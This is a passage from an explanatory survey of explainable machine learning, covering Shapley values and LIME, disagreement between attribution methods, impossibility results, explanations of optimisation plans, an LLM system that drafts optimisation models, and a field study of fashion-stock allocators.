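Their method also can't find a fault that never varies. If an oven has always run at the same wrong temperature, the data contain no batches made at the right one, and a model won't attribute any difference in yield to temperature. Engineers have to vary the temperature deliberately to discover the problem.

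### The order of the steps

Wafers go through processes in a fixed order, but Shapley values average over every order. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, object that this includes routes no wafer could take, such as forming a pattern without etching. They also object to using the average of all wafers as a reference, since wafers from the same lot share much of their history. TreeSHAP as described above doesn't plug in averages, so the second criticism applies less directly to the Swiss study. A third criticism is that Shapley values explain the prediction rather than the outcome, so if a model predicts a yield of 85 and the batch comes out at 40, they account for the 85.

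Miyaguchi and colleagues propose a version that follows the real order. The score of step i is

sᵢ = f(steps 1 to i as they happened, the rest at reference values) − f(steps 1 to i − 1 as they happened, the rest at reference values).

If A comes before B in the two-input example, A now receives 4 and B receives 6, which reverses the ranking. In the Swiss experiment, yield was 47.8 points lower on the worst route than on the best. Averaging over both orders assigns 6.4 points to implantation and 41.4 to etching. If implantation comes first, as it appears to from the process numbers, the ordered version assigns 0.3 to implantation and 47.5 to etching. Etching is the main problem either way, but an engineer might repair the implantation machine based on the averaged figures and leave it alone based on the ordered ones.

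Following the order of the process steps helps identify when a wafer went wrong. It is less helpful for choosing a repair when two faults do damage only in combination, because all of that damage is attributed to the later step, even if the earlier one is cheaper to fix. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), on why an average changes from one period to the next, also favours a fixed order. It points out that averaging over causally impossible orders measures a different quantity from a step's contribution given its causes. The fixed-order approach requires the analyst to know the causal order.

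Miyaguchi and colleagues tested their method on 572 wafers from a research factory in Albany, New York. Each wafer had 23,498 possible measurements, but 94% of the entries were missing. They filled the gaps using wafers with a similar history and fitted a logistic regression, which caught 80% of the bad wafers. For one bad wafer, the predicted risk jumped long before the final check, so the factory could perhaps have stopped work on it months earlier.

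In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) criticize the Swiss study by name and do not use a reference point. After each step, they estimate the lowest level of defects a wafer could still reach if every remaining step went as well as possible. A step that raises this estimate from 2 to 5 scores 3. On 787 wafers, the largest increases coincided with unusually long waits at certain tools, which engineers already suspected of causing the defects. The new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual defect levels, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method. However, the new model used a neural network and the earlier one was linear, so the higher correlation is little evidence that the new model's attributions were better. Neither Albany study tested whether changing a process reduced defects.

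### Explanations in other factories

Other recent manufacturing studies also did not test their methods on a production line. Figueroa, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP Analysis for Diagnosing Anomalies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, apply Shapley values to artificial data to trace poor quality to a stage of production. *CLAIRE* (2026) finds pairs of sensor readings that may together signal a failure, and leaves their physical interpretation to experts. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to improve the predictive model itself, which is a safer use because developers can check the result on held-out data.

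The Swiss factory began with 200 processes and did not know which one to change, but a factory that is already considering a specific action can estimate its effect directly. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz and Schacht, 2024) studies whether to send a lot of white LEDs back for an optional correction before the final inspection. The method estimates how much the correction would raise the yield for lots in different conditions, and recommends it where the gain exceeds the cost. The paper reports a yield improvement of 2–3% on real production data. The estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to rework a lot and its final quality.

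## When explanation methods disagree

The Swiss chip factory could test its explanations by sending wafers through different machines. A lender or a court can rarely run such an experiment, and a second explanation method may explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

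The data scientists did not compare the sizes of the numbers, because each method has its own scale. They looked at which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that explanations A and B have in common:

agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

Stricter versions count a shared input only if it also has the same sign, the same rank, or both. In a hypothetical example, two explanations address why a model rated a defendant high-risk.

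| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (raises risk) | Prior offences (lowers risk) |
| 2 | Age (lowers risk) | Time in jail (raises risk) |
| 3 | Time in jail (raises risk) | Age (lowers risk) |

Both explanations have the same top three inputs, so the basic agreement is 1. Two of the inputs have matching signs, which gives 0.67, and one has a matching rank, which gives 0.33. No input matches in both sign and rank, so the strictest measure is 0. The researchers also compared whole orderings, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

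### How often, and who wins

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tabular data, news text and images. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether the COMPAS score would rate a defendant high-risk. For some defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

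The basic measure was higher on the COMPAS data, but those data have only seven inputs. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and lists drawn at random would average 0.71. The network and a logistic regression were both 84% accurate, so an organisation with these data could have avoided conflicting explanations by using the regression and reading its weights.

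In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions. For each pair of methods, the team chose the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike, but participants still said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who saw a disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on. They picked KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the Gradient × Input method in 7%.

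About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the model better. Relying on intuition is particularly risky when looking for faults, because people who did so with the pneumonia data would have favoured an explanation that hid the surprising asthma pattern. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

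### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small, readable model to the black box's predictions around one case.

1. Describe the case in terms a person can read, such as which words a document contains.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words at random.
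3. Run the black box on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K inputs to the weighted predictions. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the case, z is an altered copy, f is the black box, D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, and in the original version it is infinite for any explanation with more than K inputs. An exact search under that limit would take too long, so the software selects K inputs with a lasso and then fits their weights by least squares. Explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies.

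The method can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The width σ can completely change the answer. Suppose a borrower has five open accounts, and a black-box model would predict the risks below if only the number of accounts changed.

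| Open accounts | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 28% | 18% | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Weight when σ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Weight when σ = 2 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Since the weights are symmetric, the slope of the fitted line is Σwdr / Σwd², where w is the weight, d is the number of accounts above or below five, and r is the risk. With σ = 1, the slope is +1.0, so each extra account appears to add a percentage point of risk. With σ = 2, the slope is −1.9, so each extra account appears to remove almost two points. The sign changes at about σ = 1.2. Both lines are correct fits, but the line for σ = 1 mostly reflects opening or closing a single account, while the line for σ = 2 reflects the trend from three accounts to seven.

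*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that such reversals can happen with the standard method for tables, and recommends a large width to avoid them. A large width makes the explanation steadier but less local, which defeats some of its purpose. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) adds that even a small change in width can alter the size of the weights, and advises against relying much on their exact values.

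LIME's results also vary by chance, because the altered copies it uses are random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of the same prediction model when an input is entered as exact values and when it is entered as a few ranges. With five or more ranges, the switch changed LIME's results no more than rerunning LIME did. Shapley values changed substantially for up to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class, but mainly in size rather than in which input ranked first.

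### Different questions about one model

Explanation methods can disagree even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points of risk for each late payment and 0.1 points for each percent of the credit limit in use. A borrower has one late payment and uses 40% of the limit. The average borrower has 0.5 late payments and uses 45%.

| Method | What it measures | Late payments | Credit in use |
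|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score per unit of the input | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gradient × Input | Contribution compared with a value of zero | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Shapley value | Contribution compared with the average borrower | +1.0 | −0.5 |

All six numbers are correct, even though credit use ranks first by one method and last by the others, and its sign turns negative when the comparison is with the average borrower, who uses more. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, one of whom described two explanations of a loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first. But both explanations could be correct if the applicant had never been bankrupt, because bankruptcy raises the risk in general and its absence would have lowered this applicant's risk compared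 with the average.

The same distinction explains a pattern in the study's results. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby points. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along the path from a baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the distance between them. The slope methods agreed poorly with the methods that multiply by a distance.

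Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the choices behind an attribution, including its baseline, its neighbourhood and how it handles missing inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple function to the black box and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they score the fit. No method can be best for every neighbourhood. So when two methods agree, that is weak evidence that either is right for the user's purpose, since both may use a neighbourhood that the user doesn't care about.

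### What an attribution can't reveal

People often read a positive attribution for income as a sign that more income would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their result, which appeared in a journal in 2024, covers every attribution method with two properties:

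- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline.
- **Linear:** if a model adds up separate curves, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the class of possible models can combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

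A model whose only input is income shows why the result holds. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk for one borrower and 20% on average. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be +10 points. Risk could rise with income around this borrower in one such model and fall in another, as long as the predictions for other incomes bring both averages to 20%. The attribution is +10 points either way, so nobody can infer from it whether risk rises or falls with income there.

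Formally, let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance of ruling it out when the model has a specified alternative, each for the least favourable model. For any test based only on the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no such test can beat that trade-off. This result covers the worst case, so ordinary trained models may be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They asked whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were local, but no method was reliable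 in every test.

Boosted trees fall outside the theorem's assumptions because their predictions change in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that does cover trees. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the user sees explanations of many cases. They become informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. A boosted model with 500 trees of depth 6 has such a limit, since it is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 3,000, but the proof then needs a sample larger than 2³⁰⁰⁰. In practice, a guarantee of this kind helps only with small trees.

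Retraining can create a further conflict when inputs such as debt and income are correlated. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely more on debt and the other more on income. A ranking of inputs that is faithful to each model must then change from one to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can order every such pair, stay faithful to each model and remain stable across them. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the proof. An analyst who wants a stable ranking can report the two inputs as tied.

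### An irrelevant input in first place

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with exact Shapley values, so approximation error cannot be the cause of the disagreement. Their model has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 0, so the output is 0.

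When inputs 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, changing any one of them alone would flip the output, but changing input 1 alone would have no effect. Yet input 1 has the largest Shapley value, at 0.172, while the other three have −0.120 each.

This happens because Shapley values also average over situations in which the other inputs are still unknown. Three of the 16 possible cases have an output of 1, and in all three, input 1 is 0. Learning that input 1 is 0 therefore doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. This information is useful to someone who knows nothing else about the case, but useless to someone who knows the other inputs and wants to change the output.

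The researchers then checked all 65,534 non-constant four-input functions of this type. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case, although this affected no more than about a tenth of all cases. An irrelevant input came first in only 1.9% of the functions. These are small artificial functions with every combination of inputs equally likely, so the percentages do not apply to credit models. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the counterexamples to any number of yes-or-no inputs.

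*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the possible defence that Shapley values measure something other than logical relevance, because a value of zero for a decisive input would mislead people whatever its technical meaning. That is a good reason not to show a ranking by Shapley value to an applicant who wants to know what to change. It is a weaker objection to the factory's use of Shapley values, where engineers wanted a list of possible causes and then ran an experiment.

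### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. In the example with five open accounts, the borrower can see from the row of predicted risks, without a fitted line, that closing one account would lower the score's estimate and closing two would raise it.

The number of model runs needed depends on how many inputs change together. If small changes in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At the speeds in the September benchmark, those runs would take about one second for a tuned CatBoost model and nine for TabPFN-3.5. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the guarantee requires a known limit on how fast predictions can change,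 which boosted trees lack because their predictions jump. For a single input, however, a developer can get the exact curve for an applicant by listing every threshold the trees use for that input and running the model once in each gap.

Where querying the model directly is impractical, a developer can test an explanation method on a model for which the correct explanation is known. One test in *Explaining the Explainer* uses a function that depends on only two of its inputs, and LIME gave the others weights close to zero. A lender could similarly add a column that its model does not use and check whether a method assigns it any importance. Passing such a test is good evidence only for the question tested. For example, a method that correctly identifies which inputs a model uses may still get the direction of their effects wrong.

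*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but explanations that agree can still be wrong, and the training changes the model to suit its explanations.

### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation goes further than a complaint about particular methods. It has four steps:

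1. An explanation that matched a black box on every case would be an equivalent model.
2. If people could read it, the organisation could use it and discard the black box.
3. If no readable equivalent exists, every readable explanation is wrong about some cases.
4. Users cannot tell which cases those are, so they should not trust the explanation, or the black box it describes, with high-stakes decisions.

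The first three steps are sound for a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the whole black box. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves accepted that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start from the same conflict in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. A simple surrogate may diverge from the black box, but a closer one may be too complex to read. Their algorithm offers users a range of trees to choose from. The second step needs qualifying because a black box may still help in finding the readable model, as in the pricing experiments by Biggs and colleagues.

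The argument is weaker against explanations that make a narrower claim, because these can be completely accurate without copying the whole model. In the four-input example, "inputs 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, so the output is 0" is exactly true, though it leaves out most of the model. Günther and colleagues prove that rules with no exceptions and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest are informative even about trees of unlimited depth. In practice, counterfactual software uses heuristics that do not guarantee the closest answer. Exact rules are hard to compute for large models and may need so many conditions that nobody would want to read them.

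The fourth step overstates the problem for anyone who can run both models. A bank can compare the surrogate's prediction for an applicant with the black box's and withhold the explanation if the two differ. A rejected applicant usually can't do this. Even when the predictions match, the two models may have reached them in different ways, as Rudin argued about race and COMPAS.

Even if the argument against explanations succeeds, a readable model may not be the better choice for every decision. A retailer might reasonably use an unexplained black box to forecast sales if it checks the forecasts against what customers buy. When a lender refuses a loan, it owes the applicant accurate reasons, so it has to weigh the accuracy it would lose with a readable model against the work of proving that each reason it gives is true of the black box.

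## Explaining routes, rosters and production plans

A lender can turn a predicted risk into a decision by applying a cut-off. Delivery companies, hospitals and factories often feed their forecasts into an optimiser instead, which is software that searches for the cheapest plan within constraints such as shift length or machine capacity. Even a completely faithful explanation of the forecasts may not explain the plan, which depends on how the options compare.

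Suppose a van can take a north route over a bridge or a south route through a tunnel. Both start on the same depot road.

| Change in forecast | North route | South route | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | 41 min | North |
| Bridge 2 minutes slower | 42 min | 41 min | South |
| Tunnel 30 minutes slower | 40 min | 71 min | North |
| Depot road 30 minutes slower | 70 min | 71 min | North |

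After an accident on the depot road, a feature attribution would correctly show that the accident is the main reason for the 70-minute forecast. But the accident does not affect the choice of route, while a two-minute delay on the bridge would reverse that choice.

### When would the other route win?

A counterfactual for a single prediction changes the inputs until the prediction flips. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, change them until a different plan wins. In their main setup, a random forest compares today's context x₀ (such as the time and the weather) with past days and gives each past day i a weight wᵢ. The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest weighted average cost. Someone who prefers another plan can then ask for the nearest context x in which it would have done at least as well:

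minimise d(x, x₀) subject to Σ wᵢ(x) × [cᵢ(other plan) − cᵢ(recommended plan)] ≤ 0,

where cᵢ is a plan's cost on past day i. In an invented example, the south route took 4 minutes longer than the north route on one past day, 3 minutes less on another and 2 minutes less on a third. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the south route is 0.7 minutes slower on average. In a context with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it is 0.6 minutes faster.

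A third plan might still beat both, so a stricter version requires the other plan to be the best of all. The algorithm finds a context that meets the first condition, runs the optimiser there, and rules that context out if yet another plan is better.

Forel and colleagues applied the method to Uber travel times in downtown Los Angeles, using 1,000 past observations. At midday, the optimiser recommended a north route over a company's alternative to the south. Changing the time of day, one of seven context features, from midday to morning made the south route the best available. Finding this change took about a minute. The researchers infer that the south route has more traffic at midday than in the early morning. But the result concerns the difference between the routes, so the north route could equally be slower in the morning than at midday.

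Sometimes no answer exists. If the preferred plan cost more than the recommended one on every past day, no context can favour it.

### What could a rejected supplier change?

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, change the optimiser's inputs, such as prices and requirements. Their main example comes from the UN's World Food Programme, which looks for the cheapest basket of food that meets nutritional needs. In a simplified version with two suppliers, the cheapest basket contains only wheat from Supplier 1. Supplier 2 wants to know which price changes would let it sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. There are three versions of this question.

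| Version | Condition | Supplier 2's new prices | What the optimiser then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | A basket with these goods costs no more than today's | Wheat from 500 to 29 | Only Supplier 2's wheat |
| Weak | Such a basket ties for cheapest or wins | Beans from 1,434 to 150, rice from 1,336 to 75 | Only Supplier 1's wheat |
| Strong | Every cheapest basket has these goods | None found in two hours | – |

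In the relative version, savings on wheat pay for the expensive beans and rice, but the optimiser can buy the cheap wheat and leave out the rest. In the weak version, beans, rice and Supplier 1's wheat all cost 150 per gram of fat, the nutrient that limits the basket, so the baskets cost the same and the software happened to pick wheat. A supplier that followed either answer would have cut its prices and still sold no beans or rice.

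The strong version answers the supplier's question, but it is the least reliable to compute. When Supplier 2 could change its products' nutrients too, the software's answer included free beans with no calories. This is probably a numerical error, since the resulting basket has 1 gram of fat but the model requires 35 grams. In the full problem with five suppliers, relative answers took milliseconds, but the researchers could not obtain strong answers they trusted.

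Kurtz and colleagues also recommend a simpler method of forcing the rejected option into the plan and reporting how much worse the plan becomes. For the van, the explanation would be that the south route takes one minute longer. This usually needs only one more run of the optimiser.

Routes and rosters are harder to explain because they consist of yes-or-no choices. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a counterfactual for such a plan is in general a harder class of problem than finding the plan. In 960 tests with 10 to 40 items and small permitted changes, the software found the smallest change in 668, established that none existed in 250, and reached the ten-hour limit in the other 42.

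In one test, the optimiser had to choose items weighing at least 2,358 in total, and picked three that weighed 2,401. The smallest change that got a particular rejected item chosen was to make those three a combined 44 units lighter, which put them one unit below the minimum. This shows how close the decision was, but the rejected item's supplier can't act on it, because the change was only to the other items.

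### A small tree of ready-made plans

Another approach is to restrict the optimiser to a few plans that people can learn. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, use past cost scenarios to choose two or four fixed plans, together with a small decision tree that selects among them. In their example, an organisation funds two of five projects whose costs vary. From ten scenarios, the algorithm produced this rule:

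| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs 5.5 or less** | Fund 2 and 3 | Fund 2 and 5 |
| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | Fund 3 and 5 | Fund 1 and 5 |

Over the ten scenarios, the rule has a total cost of 63. Always funding projects 3 and 5, the best fixed choice, costs 93, and picking the cheapest pair in each scenario costs 53. The rule therefore achieves 30 of the possible 40 points of savings, or 75%, on the scenarios used to build it.

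On simulated road grids, trees that chose among four routes came within about three percentage points of an unrestricted choice among four routes. Real traffic was much less predictable. On 4,363 snapshots of Chicago traffic, half of them held out for testing, four-route trees captured only 17.6% of the possible saving. Trees that could test only the day and time captured 2.7%, so rules such as "take this route before 7 a.m." saved very little.

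The most useful tests concerned current conditions on particular roads, many along the Lake Michigan shore. A driver with live traffic data for the whole network could run a route planner and get the full saving. Goerigk and Hartisch did not test an unrestricted choice among four routes in Chicago, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the readable tree and how much from having only four routes.

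*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) loosens the restriction by having the tree choose features of a plan instead of a complete plan. A tree for the van could then specify the bridge and leave the choice of other streets open.

### Learning the rules that experts follow

Experienced planners often have preferences that nobody has written down. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, try to recover them from past plans. Inverse optimisation works backwards from decisions to an objective that would explain them. The researchers assume that an expert respects all the known constraints and minimises

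cost(x) − Σ dᵣzᵣ,

where x is the plan, zᵣ can be 1 only if the plan follows rule r, and dᵣ is the reward for following it. The expert can break a rule when doing so saves enough. Both the weights in the cost and the rewards have to be learned.

Suppose a driver took a 42-minute route that finished one neighbourhood before starting the next, although a 40-minute route was available. If the objective counts only minutes, the driver's choice is 2 points worse than the best. With a reward of 3 for finishing a neighbourhood, the driver's route scores 39 and the faster one 40, so the choice is now the best. The algorithm looks for weights and rewards that make the experts' total shortfall as small as possible:

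1. Choose trial weights and rewards.
2. Run the optimiser on every past case with those values.
3. Wherever its plan scores better than the expert's, add that plan to a list of rivals.
4. Refit the values so that the experts' plans score as well as possible against the rivals, and repeat until no new rivals appear.

**Shift assignment.** The first test used artificial rosters with five workers and ten periods. The simulated planner weighed labour costs against a preferred pattern of staffing over the day, and kept one worker off late shifts only when demand was low. The method recovered the general shape of these preferences. The planner's rosters scored within 0.11% of the best under the learned objective, but the predicted rosters differed from them by 5.54%. Rosters with nearly equal scores can assign people differently, so a good score does not guarantee an accurate prediction of who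 works when.

The second simulated planner planned production of up to 15 products at three facilities, with at most five products at each. With 500 training plans and candidate rules for every possible limit, the prediction error fell below 0.005 relative to total production time. Without the rules, the errors were large when the limit was tight, though Holani and colleagues give no figure in the text. The learned weights for the five-product rule are between −206 and −289, but in the printed formula, a rule the planner wants to follow should have a positive weight. This mismatch is probably a notation error, but it would confuse anyone inferring the planner's preferences from the weights.

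Both tests favour the method, because the researchers generated the plans with the same kind of model they then fitted. The tests show that the algorithm can recover a rule, but not that real planners follow such a rule.

**Amazon deliveries.** The third test used 6,112 real routes for training and 3,072 for testing. Drivers tended to finish a group of zones before moving on, rather than simply minimising travel time. Each zone has a code such as P-12.3C, and the researchers tested rules that grouped zones by parts of the code. The best first rule kept together zones that differed only in the digit after the point, such as P-12.1C and P-12.3C. The best second rule kept together all zones with the same code before the point, such as P-12. The table shows the Amazon Score, which measures how far a predicted route differs from the driver's, with zero meaning an exact match.

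| Rules | Score using distances between zones | Score after learning zone-to-zone costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0633 | 0.0571 |
| One | 0.0593 | – |
| Two | 0.0573 | 0.0533 |
| Three | 0.0576 | – |

Two rules alone predicted routes about as well as learned costs for travel between individual zones. A dispatcher could read the two rules, but not the 9,900 costs that a depot with 100 zones would need, one for each ordered pair of zones. The most accurate model uses both rules and costs, so it is only partly readable. It scores 6.7% better than the best model without rules.

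The rules also made the predicted routes more like the drivers'. Without the rules, predicted routes crossed between the larger groups of zones 24% to 32% more often than the drivers' routes did, and adding the rules brought the number of crossings to within 4% of the drivers'.

Analysts must supply the candidate rules, so the method cannot find a habit that nobody thought to include. Earlier studies of the same routes had already reported that drivers group zones. The results do not show that grouping is good practice, because the score measures similarity to the driver's route, not speed. The zone codes come with Amazon's data, so the pattern may partly reflect how the company organises deliveries.

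### Optimisation models written by language models

All these methods need someone to write the optimisation model first. Language models can now draft one from a plain-language description, and *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also explains its draft. The system extracts the parameters, variables, objective and constraints, and attaches a quotation from the description to each element. The language model then gives each of these four parts a confidence score from 0 to 100, with a short comment. The system produces three drafts, using the comments on earlier drafts to guide later ones, and keeps the draft whose lowest score is highest. Another component writes the code and runs a suitable solver.

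In one example, a manager must assign five workers to five stations on an assembly line. The first draft maximised the sum of the stations' speeds, although the slowest station limits the whole line. The trace did not reveal the mistake, because it linked the objective to a relevant quotation about maximising "overall production capacity". The confidence check caught it, with a score of 30 and a comment about the bottleneck. The final draft gave the correct capacity of 5 pieces a minute, where the first would have reported 28. In this case, however, both objectives lead to an optimal roster, because at the workers' published speeds the assignment with the highest sum also has a slowest station of 5.

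Across three sets of problems and eight language models, COOPA got an average of 64.8% of answers right, compared with 61.6% for the next-best system. With GPT-5.2, the best of the eight models, it got 70.6% right, and newer models may do better. The confidence scores help but can be wrong, since the same language model produces both the drafts and the scores. Choosing a draft by its scores instead of keeping the first one improved the result 181 times and made it worse 95 times.

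Quotations also do little to help reviewers find omissions. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of an earlier system in which 56.3% of sampled modelling errors came from incomplete models. A missing constraint has no entry, so there is no quotation to check. To find it, a reviewer would have to search the description for requirements that none of the entries quote.

### Evidence from planners

Li and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether quotations and confidence scores help people find errors. Forel and colleagues, Kurtz and colleagues, Goerigk and Hartisch, and Holani and colleagues also report no user studies with planners.

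Kurtz and colleagues describe two cases from practice, but neither isolates the effect of an explanation. In one, Netherlands Railways staff objected that the first schedules for the 2006 timetable were boring because every day was much the same. They accepted a later version after the railway took this complaint into account and explained the schedule better, so the improvement in the schedule may have mattered more than the explanation.

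In Boston, an optimised plan for school buses and start times would have saved an additional $12 million a year and cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the start times of 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour. Some of the communities that stood to lose objected strongly to the new start times, which an explanation would not have changed, and the school district did not carry out the plan.

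## Allocating stock to fashion stores

Research on explaining routes and rosters has produced little evidence about how planners use the explanations, but a field experiment at a fashion company examined a similar task. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to ship to each store. A store that gets too few loses sales, while one that gets too many holds stock that another could have sold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators used two algorithms, one interpretable and one not. Allocators accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable algorithm and made better decisions with it.

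### Two ways to forecast a store's sales

Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, identifies the company as Tapestry, whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, allocators got recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃,

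where s₁ to s₃ are the weekly sales and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a store sold 4, 6 and 12 handbags in three successive weeks, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The forecast is 0.8 + 1.8 + 6 = 8.6 handbags. (These numbers are invented.) An allocator can check this on paper and see that the latest week accounts for most of it. If she thinks a promotion doubled that week's sales, she can replace the 12 with a 6, which gives 5.6.

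For the other half, a machine-learning algorithm made recommendations using 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. Its calculation was too complex for allocators to follow. Both algorithms produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgments.

DeStefano and colleagues say the two algorithms performed similarly, so better forecasts alone should not explain the result. The difference came from how staff used the advice when they felt very uncertain about demand. According to Brown, overruling the readable algorithm led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue when the two algorithms performed about equally well. Brown does not give the size of these effects.

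### Overconfident troubleshooting and trusted colleagues

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. The researchers offer two explanations.

They call the first overconfident troubleshooting, in which an employee rejects a readable algorithm's recommendation because they believe they understand a complex process better than they do. Allocators made up stories connecting the rule's inputs to its output, then overruled it because of them. In the handbag example, the allocator may be right about the promotion, but the store may also have gained regular customers, and she could not tell which from the formula. Rudin's case for readable models relies on people combining a model with facts it lacks, as judges are supposed to do with the seriousness of a charge. Tapestry's allocators had that opportunity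 but generally used it badly.

The second explanation is "social proofing", from psychologists' term for taking guidance from other people's behaviour when a situation is unclear. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning algorithm. They could not examine how it worked, so they relied on the judgement of these colleagues, who had the same experience as they did. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and opacity.

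### Was it the opacity?

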